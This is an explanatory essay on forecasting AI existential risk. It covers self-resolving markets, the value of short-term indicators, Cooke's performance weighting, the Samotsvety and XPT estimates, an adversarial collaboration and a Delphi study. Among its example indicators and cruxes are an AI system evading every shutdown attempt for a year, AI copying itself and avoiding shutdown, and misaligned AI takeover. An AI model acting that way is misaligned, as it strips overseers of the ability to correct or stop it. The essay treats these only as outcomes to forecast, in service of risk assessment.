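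The remedy is to collect enough independent evidence after her report that a lie would have little effect on the final forecast. Suppose each person's private evidence points to the right answer with a fixed probability, and that people's evidence is independent given the outcome. The proof in Srinivasan and colleagues then implies that the following numbers of later forecasters are enough for her to expect the final forecast to be within one percentage point of her true estimate, whatever she reports.

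| Chance that one person's evidence points the right way | Later forecasters needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 45 |
| 60% | 149 |
| 55% | 461 |

Even one percentage point is more than twice the XPT superforecasters' estimate of the risk. Suppose a market scored participants only if at least 149 people forecast after them, and otherwise paid them the flat fee. If it closed after an average of 169 people, the number who took part in the XPT, each participant would have only about a 41% chance of being scored.

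The proof also assumes that everyone has the same prior beliefs and knows that everyone else does. On AI risk, people with the same evidence reach very different estimates, so a trader might do better by guessing whether the last person will be a sceptic than by studying the question. Forecasters who have read the same arguments also don't supply independent evidence. The model also omits the cost of acquiring information, which Srinivasan and colleagues leave to future work. If an hour of research earns $10, many people will copy the current estimate and earn nothing.

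*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical still. It compares such a market to a bubble, in which prices have no fundamental value behind them. It also describes a market that correctly predicted 75% of the results when scientific findings were retested. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. However, the traders had made their predictions believing that real results would decide their winnings, so the market's accuracy does not show that self-resolving markets work. Srinivasan and colleagues themselves call for experiments with their design.

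### Short-term questions as stand-ins

Organisers can avoid some of these problems by paying for forecasts of events that will be settled soon and whose outcomes would change the long-range estimate. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) describes such proxies for long-run outcomes as hard to find, and proposes testing how well forecasters predict one another's judgements of which questions are most informative.

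To calculate the value of an indicator, the organiser asks each forecaster for three probabilities: the chance c that the indicator event happens, the long-range risk u₁ if it does, and the risk u₀ if it doesn't. Her overall estimate should equal

c × u₁ + (1 − c) × u₀

If it doesn't, she needs to revise at least one number. Learning whether the event has happened would then reduce the expected squared error of her long-range forecast by

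c(1 − c)(u₁ − u₀)²

An indicator is therefore useful if its result is uncertain and the two possible results would lead to very different estimates. The table compares three invented indicators for someone who puts the risk of extinction at 3%. The last two columns show how much each indicator would reduce her expected penalty under the Brier and logarithmic scores.

| Event by 2030 | Chance | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Reduction, Brier | Reduction, logarithmic |
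|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does nearly all AI research without human direction | 20% | 10% | 1.25% | 4% | 12% |
| An AI system evades every attempt to shut it down for a year | 1% | 50% | 2.5% | 8% | 8% |
| AI sets a record on a particular test | 50% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The test record would be the most uncertain result, but she would learn almost nothing about extinction from it. The ranking of the other two depends on the scoring rule, because the logarithmic score gives more credit for distinguishing a 1.25% risk from a 3% one.

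A government might care more about whether the result would change a decision. Suppose a safety programme costs $1 billion and is worth $20 billion multiplied by the risk, so it pays for itself only if the risk is above 5%. At 3%, the government wouldn't fund it. The first event has a 20% chance of happening and would raise the programme's value to $2 billion, a net gain of $1 billion. Waiting for that indicator is therefore worth $200 million, before counting any cost of delay. The shutdown indicator offers a 1% chance of a $9 billion gain, so it is worth $90 million. The test record is worth nothing because neither result would change the decision.

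The organiser can score the 20% in 2030, but not the 10% or the 1.25%. If the event happens, the organiser can ask the forecaster for a new estimate and compare it with the 10%. A new answer of 3% would suggest that her original conditional estimate was careless or that other events had changed her mind. An answer of 10% would show that she was consistent, but not that her estimate was right.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead people who use them to choose policies. In an example from Karger and colleagues, a forecaster who thinks masks save lives might still predict more deaths with a mask mandate than without one, because governments are more likely to impose a mandate when a pandemic is severe. Similarly, forecasters might predict a higher risk from AI if there is an international pause in its development, because alarming events might have prompted the pause. Karger and colleagues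 therefore ask forecasters to suppose that the policy takes effect immediately, with everything else unchanged. Ordinary conditional forecasts are still right for indicators, because an indicator is meant to show what kind of world we are in.

Indicators may be most useful to an outsider who doesn't know which forecasters to trust. Suppose one forecaster's estimates match the first row of the table. A second forecaster gives AI-run research a 5% chance by 2030 and puts the risk of extinction at 2% if it happens and 0.3% if it doesn't, or 0.38% overall. If it happens, the gap between the two forecasters' risk estimates widens from 2.6 percentage points to 8. But the first forecaster had considered it four times as likely, so an outsider who began by trusting them equally should now give her 80% of the weight. The outsider's own risk estimate would rise from 1.7% to 8.4%. If AI-run research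 doesn't happen by 2030, the outsider's estimate would fall to 0.7%.

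## Weighting forecasters by record and letting them discuss

Organisers use rewards to make each forecaster more careful. They can also give more weight to people with good records, or let participants try to persuade one another. Weighting has worked fairly well in engineering and environmental risk, but on AI risk neither method has brought the high and low estimates much closer together.

### Selecting and weighting by record

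The simplest approach is to keep the best forecasters and ignore the rest. The Good Judgment Project did this by naming the top 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters" each year. But top scores are partly luck. If skill accounts for half the variation in scores, someone who scores two standard deviations above average this year should expect to score only one standard deviation above average next year.

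The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a more refined method, called the classical model. An analyst asks experts test questions about quantities in their own field, whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. Experts answer each question with three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below. The analyst then turns each expert's answers into two scores and combines the scores into a weight, as Hanea and Nane describe in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

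The first score measures calibration. The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, and for an accurate expert the truth should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If pᵢ are those shares and sᵢ are the shares actually observed, the analyst calculates

D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

and multiplies it by twice the number of questions. The calibration score is roughly the probability that an accurate expert would get a result at least that large by bad luck (the p-value of a chi-squared test with three degrees of freedom).

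The second score measures informativeness. An expert whose ranges are enormous will be right often and tell nobody anything, so the analyst compares each range with a background range wide enough to contain every expert's values and the truth. If an expert's middle 90% covers a share w of the background and sits symmetrically within it, the score is

0.9 ln(0.9 ÷ w) + 0.1 ln(0.1 ÷ (1 − w))

Suppose two experts answer ten test questions. Expert A's ranges cover a quarter of the background and Expert B's cover a twelfth.

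| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Truth below the lowest value | 1 | 2 |
| Between the lowest and middle values | 4 | 3 |
| Between the middle and highest values | 5 | 3 |
| Above the highest value | 0 | 2 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Information score | 0.95 | 1.92 |
| Product of the two | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Weight | 77% | 23% |

If A puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% and B puts it at 20%, equal weights give 11% and these weights give 6.1%.

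The calibration score falls very quickly as misses accumulate. If the truth had fallen outside B's ranges on six of the ten test questions instead of four, with three misses on each side, her calibration score would have been 0.002. Her weight would have been about half a percent, and the aggregate would have been about 2% instead of 6%. Many analysts also set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to anyone below it.

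### Do the weights work on new questions?

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, reviewed 33 applications of the classical model from 2006 to early 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, which is a good reason to test experts before relying on them. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that performance weights beat equal weights in all but one of the same 33 studies. But that comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge them, which favours performance weights.

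A fairer test sets the weights on some of the questions and scores the result on the others. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* did this, using 80% of the questions to set the weights. Performance weights still scored higher than equal weights on the product of calibration and information in 26 of the 33 studies. Equal weights did better on calibration alone, but performance weights made up for this with much narrower ranges. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment*, a study of whether the fish would establish themselves in Lake Erie, likewise found that the performance-weighted combination did somewhat worse on new questions but still better than equal weights.

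Part of the improvement people credit to performance weighting comes from pooling experts' whole distributions instead of averaging their medians. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) used the equally weighted average of experts' medians as their baseline. Taking the median of the pooled distribution improved point predictions by 58% with performance weights and by 29% with equal weights, so half of the gain required no information about anyone's record.

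### What the weights would need for AI risk

To weight forecasts of AI extinction this way, an analyst would need test questions that draw on the same knowledge. In an engineering study, experts might estimate past failure rates for valves before estimating the failure rate of a new one. No comparable past rate exists for AI takeovers. The analyst could ask about benchmark scores or investment instead, but in the XPT, short-range accuracy on such questions had almost no relation to long-run risk estimates.

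Weights based on such questions would therefore barely change the average. They would also make it noisier by making it depend on fewer people. If two experts have independent errors, equal weights give an effective sample size of two, but weights of 77% and 23% reduce it to 1 ÷ (0.77² + 0.23²), or about 1.5.

The classical model also rewards narrow ranges, and a single probability has no range. Since the advantage on new questions came from narrowness, much of it could disappear when the question is whether something will happen. An analyst could use Brier scores for yes-or-no test questions, but would need hundreds of them to distinguish a forecaster whose 1% is right from one whose 1% should be 0.1%.

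### Two groups with good records

Samotsvety is a forecasting group that started as a team on a public forecasting platform and then invited people with very strong records, mostly from Good Judgment Open. It published its members' forecasts of AI risk in September 2022, while the XPT was still running (Samotsvety, 2022). Both Samotsvety and the XPT's superforecasters had earned their reputations on short-range questions.

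| Group | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, 11 members | Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% |
| Samotsvety, the 5 not highly engaged in effective altruism before joining | As above | 14% |
| XPT superforecasters | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Samotsvety, 11 members | Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% |
| XPT superforecasters, follow-up | Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% |

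Some of the difference comes from the questions. An AI system could take control and leave most people alive, and Samotsvety's 25% also assumes that no other catastrophe happens first. A commenter on another Forecasting Research Institute project, who otherwise shared the worried experts' views, guessed that extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. Applying that guess to Samotsvety's figure gives 5%, which is still 13 times the superforecasters' median.

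The pooling rule can't explain the gap either. Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of odds of the rest, which usually gives a lower figure than the ordinary mean. Its members' forecasts of AI takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%, so even the lowest was about eight times the XPT superforecasters' median for extinction. The groups also don't differ mainly over whether AGI will arrive, because the gap remains when both assume it has.

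Members' social ties and their shared reading and discussion are a more likely explanation than their selection for accuracy. Some joined Samotsvety through social connections, which the group acknowledges tilted it towards effective altruism. Most had at least read Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, though a few had only skimmed it or watched a presentation, and they discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. This could have given them a better understanding of the risk than the XPT's superforecasters had, or led them to share an error. The lower figure of 14% for the five less involved members suggests that background mattered, but it is weak evidence because only three forecasts remain after the highest and lowest are dropped.

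Many forecasters have good short-range records, so how an organiser chooses among them can determine the group's estimate. Suppose 100 people have equally good records, and 80 put the risk near 0.4% while 20 put it near 25%. The median of all 100 would be near 0.4%. But a team that starts with one of the 20 and grows as members invite others could easily have a median near 25%, even though every member has an excellent record. An organiser can avoid this by setting a score threshold in advance and inviting a random sample of everyone above it. The organiser could also give Carlsmith's report to a random half of the sample to measure how much reading it changes good forecasters' estimates.

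Eli Lifland, who compiled Samotsvety's forecasts, gives them more weight than an aggregate of superforecasters, though he says he is biased about the comparison. He gives the most weight to individuals with good judgement who have thought about AI risk at great length. That is a sensible way to choose whom to read, but nobody has shown that spending more time on the question makes a forecast more accurate.

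### Anonymous rounds and open debate

Discussion might help show whom to trust when forecasters' records can't. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, panelists answer in rounds. Between rounds, they see one another's answers and reasons without names. The rounds stop after a fixed number or once the answers settle.

Open debate is better for cross-examination, since one person can ask another what a claim means and follow up on the reply. But participants know who is speaking, so a famous professor may have more influence than her argument deserves, and someone who has defended a number in front of colleagues may not want to abandon it. Anonymity reduces both problems. Feedback between rounds can also resolve apparent disagreements, such as those between people who read a definition differently.

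The XPT was closer to an open debate. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in teams that mixed the two, and finally saw the forecasts and arguments of other teams. Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes incentives for writing rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. On questions about 2100, though, organisers can see whether a rationale changed someone's mind but not whether it made their forecast more accurate.

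In their tournament paper, Karger and colleagues say the groups' failure to converge would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no outcome will embarrass them. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

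That pattern fits motivated reasoning, but it could also arise without bias. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it surpasses human abilities should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating other people's agreement is harder to explain this way, though people who mostly talk to those who share their views often make that mistake.

In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, participants blamed the format. One said feedback often took over a week to arrive, and by then he had forgotten the details of his own forecast. He also never felt connected to his teammates, about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had never seen a discussion thread change people's views on such a complicated subject, and wanted calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. These complaints suggested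 a next experiment with fewer people, more contact and a single subject.

### An adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023 and reported it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI risk, all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community recommended the concerned participants. Over eight weeks, the two groups read, discussed the question online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

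Both groups estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse so deep that humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussion may explain little of that fall, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

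The institute found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups had simply failed to engage, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. It also asked participants to find cruxes, short-term indicators whose results would most change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

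A gain of about one point is small, but there is a mathematical reason to expect that. A consistent forecaster's current estimate already allows for both possible results of an indicator, so if two people agree on how likely the indicator is, the expected gap between them after the result is the same as today's gap. An indicator is expected to narrow the gap only if they disagree about how likely it is.

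Suppose a concerned participant thinks there is a 40% chance that dangerous capabilities will appear by 2030, and would raise their risk forecast from 25% to 40% if they did or lower it to 15% if they didn't. A sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance, and would move from 0.1% to 0.55% or 0.05%. An outsider who puts the chance at 25% would expect the gap between the two risk forecasts to shrink from 24.9 percentage points to 21.1. The gap would narrow if the capabilities didn't appear, mostly because the concerned participant would become less worried, but it would widen to more than 39 points if they did.

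This didn't help much because the two groups mostly didn't disagree enough about the near future. They also tended to want different evidence. The concerned group's best cruxes were about research into controlling AI, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

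The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, a halving of the population and very low human well-being. The institute takes this as evidence that much of the dispute is about timing. That is partly right, but the question covered milder outcomes as well as a longer period. A sceptic who gives 30% here may still consider extinction very unlikely in any century. Asking about extinction alone over a thousand years, and about the wider set of outcomes by 2100, would show how much each change contributed.

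In the XPT, participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, which hints at a deeper source of disagreement. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived. Eight weeks of discussion is a short time to change such general assumptions.

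Small shifts in belief are common in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of researchers who had taken part in them. When asked whether anyone's beliefs had changed, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% gave a more complicated answer, often that both sides now had a better understanding of when each theory applied.

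### Three rounds with 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the largest Delphi study of AI risk, covered harms over five years and had rounds in September, October and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, once assuming that current practices continued and once assuming that cost-effective precautions were taken. They also rated how vulnerable various groups and industries were, and judged who was responsible for acting. Between rounds, they saw histograms of the panel's answers, anonymous comments and summaries of those comments.

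Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, a drop-out rate of 21%. That is good for a demanding survey, but drop-out can make a panel seem to agree more even when no one has changed their mind. For example, if eight of ten panelists say 5% and the other two say 50% and then leave, the mean falls from 14% to 5%. Comparing only the answers of people who finished all the rounds would avoid this.

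The published results give the panel's ratings but not how much they changed between rounds, so they don't show what the discussion achieved. The organisers have released the data, and an analyst could calculate the changes. Unchanged ratings would be hard to interpret, however, because the organisers filled in each expert's previous answers to save time. An expert who did nothing was therefore recorded the same way as one who reconsidered and kept the same answers.

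For questions about vulnerability and responsibility, the organisers declared a consensus when at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and a majority matched the median exactly. Experts agreed most at the extremes, reaching consensus on 81% of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of that difference comes from the scale. When the median is the top score, at least half the panel must have chosen it, so the majority condition is almost met even without discussion.

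The organisers set no consensus rule for the probabilities of catastrophe, and the experts still disagreed sharply about them. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the mean probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was 21.5% if current practices continued, with a 95% interval for the mean of 16.9% to 26.4%. If all 120 experts who claimed knowledge of that risk answered, that interval implies their estimates had a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points.

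### Telling evidence from conformity

When panelists converge, they may have learned something or only followed one another. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thought people would mainly treat such a change as a sign of new information (what psychologists call informational influence). They might also want to stay in step with their friends (normative influence).

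An organiser can separate these by randomly assigning panelists different feedback. Suppose a panel's average estimate is 4% and the feedback comes from a group that averages 10%. The results below are invented.

| What panelists see before answering again | New average |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% |
| The other group's reasons, without numbers | 5% |
| The other group's numbers, without reasons | 7% |
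| Both | 7.5% |

Here most of the movement came from seeing the numbers, so the final 7.5% would be poor evidence that the arguments were persuasive. Panelists may still have had good reason to move if they thought the other group knew more. To check for normative influence, the organiser could let half of the panelists answer privately and tell the other half that colleagues will see their names beside their answers. If the second half moves further towards the group, the extra movement comes from wanting to fit in.

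To test whether deference improves accuracy, the organiser would need questions with known answers, including some that the first-round majority gets wrong. The discussion is spreading information if panelists with the right answer persuade the others. But if panelists move towards the majority just as readily when it is wrong, the same procedure will also produce agreement about extinction, whatever the true risk.
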